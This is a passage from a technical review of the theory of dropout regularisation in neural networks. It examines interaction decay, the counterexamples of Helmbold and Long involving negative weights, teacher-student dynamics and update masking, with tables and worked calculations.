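For fixed weights and a fixed label, the gradient is also a function of the inputs, so Lengerich and colleagues apply the theorem to it. The parts of the gradient that depend on k inputs shrink by (1−p)ᵏ, again with a leftover. They call this factor an effective learning rate because dropout slows the learning of high-order interactions more than the learning of main effects. When they measured gradients in untrained networks, a high drop rate shrank the gradients slightly if the target depended on one input and severely if it depended on a product of four.

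The same statement holds for dropped hidden units within one layer, where k counts that layer's units, not inputs. A single hidden unit can combine many inputs, and dropout on that unit weakens their interaction only by the factor 1−p. The theorem therefore does not show that dropout in the hidden layers favours functions that depend on the inputs in a simple way. It also describes the average gradient at one setting of the weights, not the network that training produces.

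Within those limits, this account reproduces the original argument rather well. In the earlier example, two units contribute 10 and −9 when the correct answer is 1. The output is a sum, so it contains no interaction between the units, but the gradient does. If both units have an activation of 1, the gradient for the first unit's outgoing weight is 2 · (10 − 9 − 1) = 0, made up of 20 from the unit's own contribution, −18 from the second unit's and −2 from the correct answer. Dropout without rescaling at p = 0.5 halves the 20 and the −2, which are present whenever the first unit is kept, and quarters the −18, which is present only when both units are kept. The average gradient becomes 10 − 4.5 − 1 = 4.5, so gradient descent now reduces the contribution of 10.

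### Does the decay cancel the number of interactions?

A network with many inputs can overfit through a very large number of possible interactions. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the number of possible interactions among k inputs grows with k, while their effective learning rate shrinks, and that the two rates "effectively cancel". We can check this for 25 inputs, the number in their illustration, at a drop rate of one half.

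| Order k | Possible groups | Effective learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 0.125 | 287.5 |
| 4 | 12,650 | 0.0625 | 790.6 |

The product keeps growing until k = 8, where it reaches about 4,200. Dropout does reduce the imbalance considerably. There are 506 times as many groups of four as single inputs, and weighting by the learning rate lowers the ratio to 63. But the drop rate would have to be at least 0.92 for pairs not to outweigh single inputs, and above 0.997 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The cancellation is therefore only partial at the drop rates people use. The product is also a rough guide, since it assumes that a network would learn every group equally easily.

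### Experiments on noise, news posts and bicycles

Lengerich and colleagues measured the interactions in a trained network by fitting decision trees to its outputs. They first fitted trees that can use only one variable, then fitted trees of depth two to what the first trees left unexplained, and so on. The variance explained at each depth gives the strength of interactions among that many variables. On networks trained to compute known products, the method overestimated higher-order interactions with 100 samples but was accurate with 10,000.

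In their cleanest experiment, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 1,500 examples with 25 random features and pure-noise labels, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. With 32 units per layer, dropping inputs and dropping hidden units both reduced the total size of the learned effects, and both reduced the high-order effects most. With 128 units per layer, dropping inputs worked just as well, but dropping hidden units made little difference. This matters because the co-adaptation argument is about hidden units, and practical networks are usually much wider than 128. The weaker result at 128 units also agrees with the dropout penalty, which shrinks with width at a fixed drop rate.

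If the account is right, the best drop rate should fall when the true function contains high-order interactions. To test this, Lengerich and colleagues altered 20-Newsgroups, a dataset of posts that a network must sort into 20 online discussion groups. They added k features with random values between 0 and 1, and a 21st class that was the correct answer whenever all k values exceeded 0.5. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

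| k | p = 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

They report the best rates as 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 for k = 1, 2 and 3, as predicted. However, 0.25 and 0.375 tie at k = 2, 0.125 and 0.25 tie at k = 3, and most of the differences are about as large as the standard deviation between runs (0.01 to 0.04). The class balance also changes with k, since the new class contains half of the posts at k = 1 but only an eighth at k = 3. The trend is therefore weak evidence for the prediction.

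On a large data set of demand for New York's shared bicycles, which contains real interactions of two and three variables, the best drop rate was zero. Lengerich and colleagues say that their account predicts this, while the view of dropout as a generic regulariser does not. But a generic regulariser should also stop helping when data is plentiful, so the result does not favour either view over the other. Their argument would be fair for a small data set, where a generic regulariser should help.

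Weight decay reduced high-order interactions only modestly in the noise experiment. Matching dropout required weight decay so strong that training became unstable, and above a strength of 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. Early stopping did not selectively reduce high-order interactions either, but it worked well with dropout. Networks tend to learn simple functions first, and dropout delays the complex ones further, so stopping early leaves more of them unlearned.

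The early-stopping experiment has a design flaw. Lengerich and colleagues used sin(x₀)·cos(x₁), with inputs between −1 and 1, as a target with "only pair effects". But cos(x₁) varies little in that range and averages 0.84, so by their own definition x₀ alone explains 97 per cent of the target's variance. A pair effect likewise explains 97 per cent of the variance in their three-way target, which multiplies this product by x₂. The results still show that dropout slows the learning of spurious interactions, but they provide little evidence about true high-order ones.

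The account predicts that, for a given network and amount of data, the best drop rate depends on how many variables the true function combines. An account based only on how closely the network fits its data does not predict this. But the theorem does not involve sample size or bound the test risk. Weakening high-order interactions lowers that risk only if most of the ones the network would learn are spurious, which depends on the data.

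### Later and parallel tests

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They define the interaction between two units as the change in one unit's contribution to the output when the other is present, averaged over many sets of other units. Their proof that dropout weakens interactions assumes that most of the components have the same sign, which excludes units that cancel each other. They also trained networks on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, with either dropout or a penalty on the interactions.

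| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Interaction strength (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Neither | 66.2% | 21.73 |
| AlexNet | Dropout, p = 0.5 | 67.5% | 8.39 |
| AlexNet | Interaction penalty | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| VGG-11 | Neither | 61.9% | 9.26 |
| VGG-11 | Dropout, p = 0.5 | 60.9% | 8.01 |
| VGG-11 | Interaction penalty | 66.3% | 0.01 |

The penalty rows show the best of five strengths, judged by test accuracy, but all five beat dropout on VGG-11 and four did on AlexNet. This is fairly good evidence that weaker interactions can improve generalisation when data are scarce. The results are less favourable to dropout, because on VGG-11 every increase in the drop rate weakened the interactions but also lowered the accuracy. Dropout's other effects therefore outweighed any benefit from weaker interactions.

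Other work links strong interactions to overfitting without involving dropout. Zhang and colleagues gave 5 per cent of the training images wrong labels and found stronger interactions on those images than on the rest. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) describes networks that learned mostly low-order interactions at first, then learned high-order interactions that offset each other once the networks began to overfit. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained some networks to favour interactions that depend on few other inputs and others to favour interactions that depend on many. The networks that favoured few generalised better but fitted their data less well, much like networks with dropout.

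A classifier needs only the right sign, so it can still classify correctly when an interaction has shrunk. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on strings of bits with random flips, which, like dropout, weaken high-order interactions most. In one experiment, the transformers had to tell whether four particular bits out of 20 contained an odd number of ones. This is a pure fourth-order interaction, yet the true rule is still the best one for the noisy strings, and some of the transformers learned it. For randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the best rule for noisy strings was usually simpler than the true function, and the transformers typically failed to learn the true one.

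Dropout can also leave an interaction in place when the task requires it. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with drop rates of up to 0.5 to either copy the first of two inputs or compute XOR, which needs both. They measured synergy, the information that several sources give only jointly. Dropout reduced the synergy between the inputs in the copying networks but not in the XOR networks, and it increased redundancy in the hidden layers of both. After training, they removed the most synergistic hidden units one by one. The copying networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their units were gone, while the XOR networks failed quickly, with or without dropout.

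## Small networks in which the claim can be tested exactly

Experiments on trained networks mix the effect of dropout with the effects of the optimiser, the data and the chosen measure of co-adaptation. In very small models, mathematicians can work out which weights minimise the dropout objective and then inspect them. David Helmbold and Philip Long did this in two papers whose results seem to conflict. In a linear classifier, dropout penalises weights that are useful only in combination, but in a network with hidden layers it can require weights that oppose one another even when fitting the data does not.

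### A single linear classifier

Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied logistic regression with dropout on the features, where the sign of the score determines which of two classes is predicted. The exact penalty behaves differently from the approximation by Wager and colleagues, in which the penalty fades as the predictions become confident. The table continues the earlier calculation for one example, with a drop rate of one half and features equal to 1.

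| Active features | Penalty with weights of size 3 | Penalty with weights of size 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Two that agree | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Two that oppose each other | 1.15 | 14.65 |

A classifier whose weights are all zero has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and no penalty. Weights with a penalty above 0.69 therefore can't minimise the dropout objective, however well they fit the data.

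A single feature never reaches that limit. If its weight is very large, the prediction is confident whenever the feature is present, so dropout does harm only when it removes the feature, which leaves a score of zero and a loss of ln 2. Helmbold and Long prove that the penalty stays below p · ln 2 times the share of examples in which the feature is nonzero. At p = 0.5, the penalty is below 0.35 for a word that occurs in every document and below 0.0035 for a word that occurs in one document out of a hundred. This is why dropout favours rare features. The weight decay penalty does not depend on how often a feature occurs.

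When two features pull in opposite directions on the same example, however, their penalty grows without limit as their weights grow. With weights of 30 and −30, the score is 0 when both features are present, but 60 or −60 when dropout removes one of them.

Helmbold and Long then give something the original argument lacked, a formal definition of co-adaptation. Two weights are co-adapted if the loss is lower with both than with neither, but higher with either one alone than with neither. Their example has two features. In 64 per cent of cases the features are 10 and 9 and the class is positive, and in 32 per cent they are 9 and 10 and the class is negative. (Two rare cases with smaller values make up the rest.) Only the difference between the features reveals the class, so a good classifier needs a positive weight and a negative one. Weight decay finds weights of about 2.8 and −2.75, with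 these losses:

| Weights in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.69 |
| Only the first | about 8 |
| Only the second | over 15 |

These weights are co-adapted by a wide margin. Dropout with p = 0.5 finds weights of 0.035 and 0.014, which are not co-adapted, since each lowers the loss on its own. But with two positive weights the classifier puts every "9 and 10" case in the wrong class, so it errs on at least 32 per cent of examples, while the co-adapted weights make no errors. Dropout prevented co-adaptation, as its inventors said it would, but made the classifier much worse. When Helmbold and Long changed every label to positive, the result reversed, and dropout did better than weight decay.

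Two larger examples show the same preference. In the first, one feature is right 90 per cent of the time and each of the others is right only slightly more than half the time, but a majority vote among the others is always right. With more than 125 features and p = 0.5, dropout relies too much on the single good feature and errs at least 10 per cent of the time, while sufficiently weak weight decay learns the majority vote. In the second, one feature is almost always right but has tiny values, and many features with larger values are barely better than chance. Dropout gives the first feature enough weight to make use of it, while weight decay errs at least 30 per cent of the time. In a linear classifier, then, dropout favours many modest contributors over one strong one only if the modest contributors usually agree, although the analogy with conspiracies would lead us to expect that preference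 in general.

### Negative weights that the data do not need

Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, studied ReLU networks with squared loss and one output. In their setup, dropout removes each input and hidden unit with probability one half and doubles the values it keeps. Each unit may add a constant, its bias, to its weighted sum.

Half of the training examples have every input equal to 0 and the correct answer 0, and the other half have every input equal to 1 and the correct answer 1. The answer only rises with the inputs, and a network with no negative weights can fit the data perfectly. Yet Helmbold and Long prove that with more than 18 inputs and enough hidden units, every network that minimises the dropout objective has at least one negative weight. They prove the same for two inputs, where we can follow the whole argument.

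With two inputs, the all-one example reaches the hidden layer in four equally likely forms: (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). An ideal network would output 1 for the last three, but it can't do so for the first, which is identical to the all-zero example.

A network without negative weights can't produce that flat response. The ReLU function never becomes less steep as its input grows, and sums with non-negative weights keep this property in every layer. Turning on the second input must therefore raise the output at least as much when the first input is on as when it is off. If the output rises from 0.25 to 0.75 when one input is turned on, it must reach at least 1.25 when both are on. The best compromise for such a network is to output exactly these three values.

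The "first-one" construction avoids the problem with blocks of two hidden units:

- unit A outputs x₁;
- unit B outputs max(0, x₂ − x₁), so it has a weight of −1 from the first input.

If the first input survives, A outputs 2 and B outputs 0, whether or not the second does. If only the second survives, B outputs 2 and A outputs 0. The block therefore sends the same total unless dropout removes both inputs. The hidden layer contains many copies of the block, so dropout among the hidden units averages out. In the limit of a very wide layer, the two networks compare as follows.

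| Inputs after dropout | Correct answer | Probability | Best output without negative weights | First-one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| **Dropout objective** | | | **1/8** | **1/10** |

No network can get below 1/10, because the (0, 0) rows are impossible to tell apart. The first-one network approaches 1/10 as its single hidden layer gets wider, and it is already below 1/8 with 18 hidden units.

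For K inputs, a block has K units. Unit i has a weight of 1 from input i and −1 from every earlier input, so only the unit belonging to the first surviving input is active. The block's total is therefore the same however many inputs survive, unless dropout removes all K, which has probability 2⁻ᴷ. With 64 inputs, the objective for a network without negative weights is at least 1/2,304, while the objective for the first-one network approaches about 10⁻²⁰. With one hidden layer and 64 inputs, the bounds in the proof separate the two kinds of network only when there are at least about 74,000 hidden units.

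The lower dropout objective doesn't make the first-one network better at its task. The undamaged input (1, 1) never occurs in training, because dropout doubles the inputs it keeps. On that input the first-one network outputs 0.6, since A outputs 1 instead of 2, and its ordinary risk is 0.10. The best network without negative weights outputs 0.75 and has a risk of 0.0625. Training without dropout could reach zero risk. With 64 inputs, 63 of every 64 hidden units in the first-one network output zero when all the inputs are present, and serve only to deal with dropout's noise. Helmbold and Long suggest that dropout may work less well where a layer with few active units feeds a wider one, because the wide layer uses part of its capacity to control this noise.

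### Do trained networks find negative weights?

The theorem concerns the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not find, so Helmbold and Long trained networks with 6 inputs and 12 hidden units on similar data. Three examples were all zeros, and three had one pair of inputs equal to 1. Helmbold and Long ran the training ten times, each time starting from a slightly perturbed all-positive solution, for a total of 840 weights.

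| | Negative weights | Negative weights below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 0 |
| After weight decay | 7 | 0 |
| After dropout | 82 | 70 |

Dropout hardly changed the number of negative weights but made most of them much larger in magnitude. The positive weights stayed in roughly the same range, so dropout did not simply scale up all the weights. The experiment did not include a network trained with neither dropout nor weight decay, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to weight decay shrinking the weights.

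Helmbold and Long made that comparison in a different experiment, which appears in the 2017 preprint of their paper but not in the final version. They trained 1,000 pairs of networks from identical starting weights, one with dropout and one without. The dropout network ended with more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. The tendency is real but modest, and they recorded only the number of negative weights, not their size or effect. One reason for the exceptions is that a hidden unit that outputs zero on both examples never changes in ordinary training and so keeps its negative starting weights, while dropout's noise can make it active.

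### A negative dropout penalty

When dropout acts below a ReLU layer, the subnetworks no longer average to the full network, and the penalty formula for a single hidden layer fails. Helmbold and Long show this with a network of two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with every weight set to 1. The input is (1, −1) and the correct output is 8.

With every unit present, each hidden unit receives 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0 and the ordinary risk is 8² = 64. Dropout has 16 equally likely masks. The output differs from zero only if dropout removes the second input and keeps the first. Each hidden unit then receives 2, and its output doubles to 4 if dropout keeps it.

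| Masks | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 (first input and both hidden units kept) | 8 | 0 |
| 2 of 16 (first input and one hidden unit kept) | 4 | 16 |
| 13 of 16 (all others) | 0 | 64 |

The dropout objective is (0 + 2 × 16 + 13 × 64)/16 = 54, so the penalty is 54 − 64 = −10. It is negative because some of the damaged networks are closer to the correct answer than the complete one.

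The general formula explains the sign. If δ is the difference between a subnetwork's output and the full network's output f, then

penalty = average of δ² + 2(f − y) · average of δ.

In the example the average of δ is 1 and the average of δ² is 6, so the penalty is 6 − 2y. It is 6 when the correct answer is 0, zero when it is 3, and −10 when it is 8. In linear and logistic regression the penalty is never negative and doesn't depend on the correct answers. Here it depends on them, so a low penalty doesn't indicate a simpler or steadier network. A negative penalty requires a negative weight, input or bias somewhere in the network, because without one every ReLU unit stays in its linear range and the average output of the subnetworks equals the output of the full network.

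### Depth and rescaling

Helmbold and Long also show that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth while the weight-decay penalty grows roughly in proportion to it. Their example is a network with K inputs of 1, n units in each hidden layer and d layers of weights, all equal and chosen so that the output is exactly y. At p = 0.5 the penalty is

y² · [(1 + 1/K)(1 + 1/n)ᵈ⁻¹ − 1].

This is the same kind of product as in the deep linear networks of Mianjy and Arora, with the inputs as an extra layer. The penalty grows exponentially mainly because y grows with depth. With 10 inputs, 100 units in each hidden layer and y = 2ᵈ, going from three layers of weights to ten raises the penalty from about 8 to about 213,000, while the sum of the squared weights rises only from 21 to 51. Relative to y², the penalty rises only from 0.12 to 0.20. For a fixed target, depth matters little in wide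 networks. The example shows that the dropout penalty depends on the size of a network's output, which small weights in many layers can make very large.

As in the simpler models, dropout in deep ReLU networks does not depend on the units of an input or on how scale is divided between layers. The minima of the dropout objective are therefore never isolated, because each belongs to a continuous family of rescaled networks with the same value. Weight decay does depend on scale, and in a network with one hidden layer a strong enough penalty sets every weight to zero, even when the data contain a signal.

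Because of this invariance, the size of a weight in a network trained with dropout means little by itself. Such rescaling never changes the weight's sign, which is one reason to look at negative weights.

### The reply by Arora and colleagues

Arora and colleagues confirm some of these findings but argue that, "counter to the claims of Helmbold & Long", dropout does prevent co-adaptation. They kept that sentence in the version they published in 2021. Their argument is based on the fact that the penalty favors equal contributions in a network with one hidden layer.

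Helmbold and Long drop inputs and hidden units, while Arora and colleagues drop only hidden units, in a network with one hidden layer. The counterexample depends on this difference, because a single hidden layer has no input noise to remove when only hidden units are dropped. A network can then reach the minimum on the same data without negative weights, if its units all contribute equally to the output on the all-one example and output zero on the all-zero example.

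This limits the counterexample, but it is still relevant. Hinton and colleagues used input dropout on MNIST as part of the original method. In a network with several hidden layers, a narrow layer with dropout also supplies noisy inputs to the layer above, which could use the same first-one trick even if the real inputs are intact. Helmbold and Long don't prove this for hidden-only dropout, but the reply doesn't rule it out, since its argument covers only one hidden layer.

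The definitions differ as well. For Arora and colleagues, co-adaptation means that a few units dominate, which their flow index measures. For Helmbold and Long, it is "arguably" the use of negative weights to fit data that don't require them. The first-one network is co-adapted by both definitions, so the disagreement is not only about words. With all K inputs present, one unit in each block is active, and the flow index is 1/√K, or 0.125 for 64 inputs. A network with equal units and no negative weights has an index of 1. When dropout includes the inputs, the dropout objective can therefore favour the network that scores worse on the index proposed in the reply.

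### Are negative weights co-adaptation?

Hinton and colleagues were concerned about units that rely on particular other units to correct their mistakes. In a ReLU network, this kind of correction requires negative weights, because a hidden unit's output is never negative and can lower a sum only through a negative weight. However, a network can have negative weights without this kind of correction.

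Units A and B do not correct each other. If we remove either one, the other still moves the output in the right direction whenever it is active. Neither does harm alone, so the two units fail the test that Helmbold and Long proposed for weights in 2015. They are more like a main system and its backup than like the pair of units that contribute 10 and −9.

This also removes the apparent conflict with the linear classifier, where dropout heavily penalizes opposing weights. Unit B's weighted sum swings between −2 and 2 as dropout removes or keeps its inputs, like the score of a linear classifier with opposing weights. But the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and unit A contributes when B outputs zero, so most of this variation disappears from the total.

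A weaker dependence remains. Unit B ignores the second input whenever the first is present, which makes sense only because unit A already covers that case. Without A, the network would miss the all-one example whenever the first input survived. With many inputs, the later units in a block are active so rarely that each contributes almost nothing except as part of the whole set. Such units are far from the generally useful features that dropout's inventors expected units to learn.

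The counterexample refutes the idea that random removal can only make weights less dependent on one another, but it doesn't show that dropout creates co-adaptation as Hinton and colleagues defined it. Dropout adds noise, and the weights with the lowest loss under that noise can be fitted to each other as well as to the noise.

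## How hidden units change during training with dropout

Helmbold and Long's counterexamples concern the weights that minimise the dropout objective. A network reaches its weights through many small steps, and dropout changes each step in two ways. It shifts the average gradient, which is the effect of the dropout penalty. It also adds noise around that average, because each step uses one random draw of masks instead of averaging over all possible draws.

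### The average gradient and the noise around it

Suppose two hidden units each output 1 and have outgoing weights of 0.5, the correct answer is 1, and the drop rate is one half. The full network makes no error, so training without dropout would not change it. With dropout, the gradient for the first unit's outgoing weight depends on which units are dropped.

| Units present | Output | Gradient for the first weight | Difference from the average |
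|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| First only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The average gradient of 1 is the slope of the penalty, u₁² + u₂², at u₁ = 0.5. The last column shows the noise, which an analysis of the dropout objective leaves out.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, tested whether the noise from dropout's random masks matters. They trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in two small text collections, Penn Treebank (0.9 million tokens) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million). At every step they averaged each example's gradient over k different masks, which leaves the dropout objective unchanged and divides the variance of the masking noise by k. Predictions on held-out text got clearly worse as k rose, although 32 masks still led to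 less overfitting than no dropout. When they added artificial noise with the right covariance to the gradients averaged over four masks, the networks did as well as with ordinary dropout.

The co-adaptation argument gives no reason to expect this. With 32 masks per example, a unit still has to work without some of its partners, and it is trained with more combinations of partners at each step than it would be with one mask.

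Wei and colleagues then removed the masks altogether. They extended Wager and colleagues' Taylor approximation to deep networks, which gave them a formula for the penalty, and derived a second formula for the noise. The table shows the best perplexity on held-out Penn Treebank text. A perplexity of 80 means the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 80 equally likely next words, so lower is better.

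| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 |
| Penalty formula only | 84.52 |
| Penalty and noise formulas | 72.99 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |

The penalty accounts for most of the improvement over weight decay, and the noise for the rest. Like its counterpart in logistic regression, the penalty is strongest for outcomes whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1. This weighting matters, because when Wei and colleagues weighted all next words equally in the penalty, perplexity rose to 108.76, hardly better than with weight decay.

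The benefit of the noise disappeared with more data. On WikiText-103 (103 million tokens), a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one mask per example, 23.13 with two and 23.14 with four. On a fifth of that collection, the perplexities were 46.05, 46.07 and 47.40. The penalty still helped on the full collection, where training with the penalty formula alone gave 24.12 and training without regularisation gave 29.45.

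### Two units learning from the same examples

These experiments show that the noise can help, but not how it changes the hidden units. Mori and Mignacco worked this out for a teacher-student model, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher has fixed weights and M hidden units. It receives random inputs and produces the correct answers, to which they add label noise with standard deviation σ. The student has K hidden units with an S-shaped response and outgoing weights fixed at 1. Each training step uses one example, which is never reused. With very many inputs, the student's progress follows a small set of differential equations exactly, and simulations with 50,000 inputs matched them closely.

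In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit with the weight vector w\*, and the student has two, with vectors w₁ and w₂. Each student vector splits into two parts:

wᵢ = Rᵢw\* + w̃ᵢ.

The part along w\* is the signal. The rest, w̃ᵢ, is at right angles to w\* and comes from the random starting weights, the random inputs and the label noise. If w̃₁ and w̃₂ are unrelated, their effects on the output partly average out. If they are alike, the effects add up. Mori and Mignacco measure how alike they are with

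Δ̃ = (w̃₁ · w̃₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖).

They compared training without dropout to training with a drop rate of 0.32, both with label noise of 0.3. Dropout weakened each unit's alignment with the teacher, since a unit that is often dropped receives fewer updates. It also made Δ̃ much smaller, which outweighed the weaker alignment, so the student's error on new examples fell substantially.

Their equations for the start of training show where the reduction in Δ̃ comes from. With weights near zero, the student's output is near zero, so its error is minus the correct answer, and each example pushes every unit that is present in the same direction. A unit is present for a share 1−p of the examples, so the squared length of its noise part grows in proportion to 1−p. The overlap between two units' noise parts grows only when both are present, in proportion to (1−p)². The correlation between the noise parts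 therefore starts at 1−p, which is 1 without dropout and 0.68 with a drop rate of 0.32.

This kind of dependence between units is almost the reverse of co-adaptation in the original sense, in which the harm comes from units correcting one another's mistakes. Here the harm comes from units making the same mistakes. If the noise parts of two units cancelled each other, Δ̃ would be negative, which would be an advantage in the model.

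### The best drop rate and the risk of too much dropout

The more label noise there is, the more useful it is to keep the units' errors apart. For two student units, one teacher unit and a learning rate of 1, the formula that Mori and Mignacco derived for early training gives these drop rates:

| Label noise σ | Best drop rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.66 |

The best drop rate also rises with the number of student units, which Mori and Mignacco interpret as dropout preventing harmful co-adaptation. But these figures all assume a given learning rate. If we choose the learning rate and the drop rate together, the best drop rate early in training is zero, because smaller steps also keep the label noise out of the weights. Later in training, smaller steps become a disadvantage because they slow learning down.

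Later in training, the student goes through a long plateau on which every unit is equally aligned with all of the teacher's units. Without dropout, this plateau is unstable. Small differences between the units grow until each one specialises, either aligning mainly with one teacher unit or falling out of use. Mori and Mignacco show that above a critical drop rate the plateau becomes stable, so the units never specialise.

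Whether failing to specialise raises the error depends on the label noise. In their simulations with two student units and one teacher unit, little or no dropout gave the lowest error when the label noise was 0.1. When it was 1, a student that never specialised, with a drop rate of 0.3, had a lower error than a student that specialised, with a drop rate of 0.04. But Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to produce varied, individually useful features, and units that never specialise all remain blends of the same things.

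In a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, Mignacco and Mori (2025) let the drop rate change during training and computed the schedule with the lowest final error. It starts without dropout, while the units quickly pick up the signal, and then raises the drop rate gradually. With more label noise, the rise begins sooner and is steeper. Early dropout does the opposite, and it improved small vision transformers in the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues. Those transformers had many layers and reused their training images for hundreds of epochs, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that the best schedule depends on the problem.

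The model's largest limitation is that each training example is used only once. The student therefore cannot memorise a training set, so dropout has no ordinary overfitting to prevent. Mori and Mignacco leave repeated data to future work. They do show that dropout can make units' errors less alike, and that this can lower the test risk when the learning rate is large or the labels are noisy.

### Skipping updates in wide networks

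Practical networks have thousands of units in a layer, which changes the balance between the penalty and the noise. In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) study networks with one hidden layer of N units and squared loss. They divide the output by N, so that each unit contributes about 1/N of it, and multiply the learning rate by N, so that each unit still moves a reasonable distance at every step. They then prove which effects of dropout remain as N grows.

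At a fixed drop rate p, the penalty's gradient on a unit is about λ/N times the ordinary gradient, where λ is p/(1−p) and N is the number of units. With 4,000 units and a drop rate of one half, the ratio is about 1/4,000. For the penalty to stay significant as N grows, λ would have to grow in proportion to N, which would leave only a handful of units present at each step. Dropout multiplies those units' updates by 1/(1−p), which would also grow in proportion to N, so the learning rate would have to shrink by the same factor.

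| Learning rate as N grows | Share of units kept | What remains of dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Random skipping of updates |
| Shrinks to zero | Fixed | Nothing |
| Shrinks to zero | Shrinks at the same rate, but more slowly than 1/N | Random skipping of updates |
| Shrinks faster than 1/N | Of order 1/N | The penalty |
| Of order 1/N | Of order 1/N | The penalty, random skipping and noise in the output |

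All the rows are theorems except the last, which is a conjecture supported by an informal argument. Chizat and colleagues consider learning rates of order 1/N impractical and recommend that anyone who wants the penalty add it directly to the loss.

The first row describes the usual situation, a fixed drop rate and a learning rate of ordinary size. If a layer has thousands of units with small contributions, switching off half of them and doubling the rest hardly changes the output. The masks then matter only because they determine which units learn from the current step. Dropout is therefore almost equivalent to a simpler procedure, which Chizat and colleagues call the random metric technique and which we can call update masking:

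1. Run the example through the network with every unit present.
2. Compute the gradients in the ordinary way.
3. Discard each unit's update with probability p, and multiply the remaining updates by 1/(1−p).

Chizat and colleagues prove that, in the wide limit, each unit follows the same path under dropout and update masking if both use the same masks and the number of steps is fixed. In simulations with 5,000 units, the paths stayed close at first and then gradually separated.

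Update masking doesn't add a penalty. In the two-unit example above, the full network makes no error, so update masking produces a zero gradient and never changes the weights, whereas dropout pushes them towards smaller values on average. Any benefit of update masking must therefore come from the path training takes and the solution it reaches.

### How much of dropout's benefit needs missing partners?

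Chizat and colleagues compared the variants on the MNIST digits 4 and 7, using a network with 4,000 hidden ReLU units. One variant applied the masks only when computing the output, another only to the updates, and a third to both but with independent masks. Comparing the third variant with ordinary dropout isolates the penalty, which arises because dropout uses the same mask for the output and the updates. A unit is then updated only when it is present, which is also when its contribution to the output is inflated, so the error it learns from is biased against that contribution.

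Masking only the updates almost matched the test loss of full dropout. Masking the output did not help, and sometimes hurt, unless the same masks were also applied to the updates. Early in training, the loss fell faster with dropout than without it, and masking only the updates gave the same speed-up.

This result is a problem for the co-adaptation argument, which starts from the claim that dropout makes a unit's partners unreliable. With update masking, all of a unit's partners are present whenever the network computes its output, and the unit learns from the error they make together, so it can rely on a particular partner being there to correct. If update masking gives nearly the whole benefit of dropout, most of the benefit in this network did not come from missing partners.

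Under update masking, units still do not all learn from the same examples, which is the mechanism Mori and Mignacco describe. Their early-training calculation would give the same correlation of 1−p under update masking, because the student's output is near zero and removing units barely changes it. The two analyses are therefore consistent, since in both, units become less alike because they receive different updates, even if their partners are never removed.

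Chizat and colleagues propose another benefit, which is that the units that move can take larger steps than a uniform learning rate would safely allow. A step can overshoot because the units' combined effect on the output is too large, which depends on the average step size, or because individual units respond in a strongly curved way, which depends on the average squared step size. The first effect is usually much larger in neural networks, so uneven steps reduce stability only slightly. An earlier paper, *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018), makes a related argument, attributing part of dropout's effect to better optimisation. It also criticises explanations that assume reduced co-adaptation "without any question on it".

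The MNIST result may not generalise far. The task is easy, and the theorem covers only one hidden layer. The theorem also assumes that every unit's response stays within a fixed bound, so each unit contributes at most a constant divided by N. This excludes pairs of units with large, opposing contributions, which are the pairs the penalty would break up. The benefit is also not universal. In a teacher-student task with 500 training examples, update masking and plain gradient descent performed about equally well, and both beat dropout.

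### Units that align with one another

In other experiments, the penalty had a much larger effect. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, approximated dropout in the last hidden layer by training without masks on a loss that adds two terms to the training risk: the dropout penalty, and a term proportional to the learning rate that approximates the effect of taking finite, noisy steps. On 1,000 MNIST images, a network with 1,000 hidden units reached 79 per cent test accuracy without dropout and over 88 per cent with it. Adding the penalty alone gave nearly the same accuracy as dropout at every drop rate, while the other term helped only slightly.

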